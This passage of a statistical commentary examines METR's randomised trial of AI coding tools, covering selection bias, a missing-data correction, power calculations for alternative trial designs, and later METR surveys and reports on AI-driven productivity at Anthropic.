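The data are too noisy to establish METR's view that developers withheld the tasks on which AI helps most. METR's intervals imply a standard error of about 0.058 on the log scale for the overall effect. The standard error of a difference between two groups of tasks would be at least twice that, or 0.116, even if the groups were equal in size. The difference between speed-ups of 12% and 5% is only 0.077 on the same scale, less than one standard error, so it fits METR's view but provides little support for it.

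TFD also made a rough correction for missing data, assuming that half the tasks and half the developers were absent. Missing tasks got an extra speed-up of 7 percentage points, the difference between 12% and 5%. Missing developers got the largest speed-up estimated for anyone in the trial, which was 25%. With these rounded figures, the calculation is:

1. Developers in the trial: the average of 6% and 13%, or 9.5%.
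2. Missing developers: the average of 25% and 32%, or 28.5%.
3. Everyone: the average of the two, or 19%.

TFD reports a 20% speed-up, but says that its assumptions deliberately favour a large speed-up and cannot truly correct for selection. The estimate rises by 5 points for every 10 points added to the assumed speed-up of the missing developers, and the trial has no data on those developers. The result shows how much the estimate depends on the missing developers, but it is not a better estimate of the effect.

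### Other designs and their cost in power

METR is considering several ways to study productivity without these problems. One is a shorter, more intensive trial, possibly with higher pay, so that developers submit and finish more of their tasks. If pay is the main cost, returning to $150 an hour would mean a third as many tasks on the same budget. The standard error would rise from about 0.058 to 0.10, and the smallest reduction in time that the trial could reliably detect would rise from 15% to about 25%. The smaller trial would still have less total error if full participation removed a bias of more than about 8%.

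Another option is to randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks. But METR expects even more people to refuse to take part, and the design would have less statistical power because differences between developers would no longer cancel out.

Suppose 57 developers do 14 tasks each, with the same standard deviation of 0.60 as before and the same AI effect for everyone. Randomising tasks gives a standard error of about 0.042. If developers also differ in how far they overrun their forecasts, with a standard deviation of 0.3, randomising developers gives

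√(4 × (0.3² + 0.6²/14)/57) ≈ 0.090

The minimum detectable reduction doubles from 11% to 22%, and matching the original precision would take about 257 developers. Researchers could recover some of the lost precision by adjusting for a covariate, such as how far each developer overran the forecasts on a few tasks before assignment.

METR could also give everyone the same fixed tasks, which would prevent developers from choosing what to submit but make the work less realistic. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that found a 56% speed-up on a very basic web server, a task unlike most software work and probably similar to code in the model's training data. METR's other options are questionnaires, records of how developers use AI in ordinary work, and tests of agents working alone. These cost less than trials, but none randomly assigns access to AI.

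### Later results from METR

*Investigación*, the Spanish version of METR's research list, includes no newer randomised developer trial among its entries up to August 2026. METR has instead published surveys and other indirect evidence, most of which suggests larger gains than the trial found.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median estimates were that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by 3. METR warns that these answers may be too high, since developers in the first trial had overestimated the time AI saved by about 40 percentage points. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so this survey also has a selection problem. Surveying more people in the same way would make the medians more precise but would not correct either problem.

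In July, Kwa (2026) inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, where staff were merging code at eight times the 2021–2024 rate. Some of Kwa's METR colleagues dispute this conclusion. The calculation assumes that code is as concise and as good as before. The extra lines in METR's first trial cast doubt on that assumption, although 47% more code for the same work would explain only a small part of an eightfold increase.

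METR's latest report, published in November 2026, examined the pace of AI development at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Staff using its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered those answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and individual gains do not translate directly into faster progress for the company. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR judged that progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in pace, but that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times,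 a wider range than the statistical interval for the benchmark scores.
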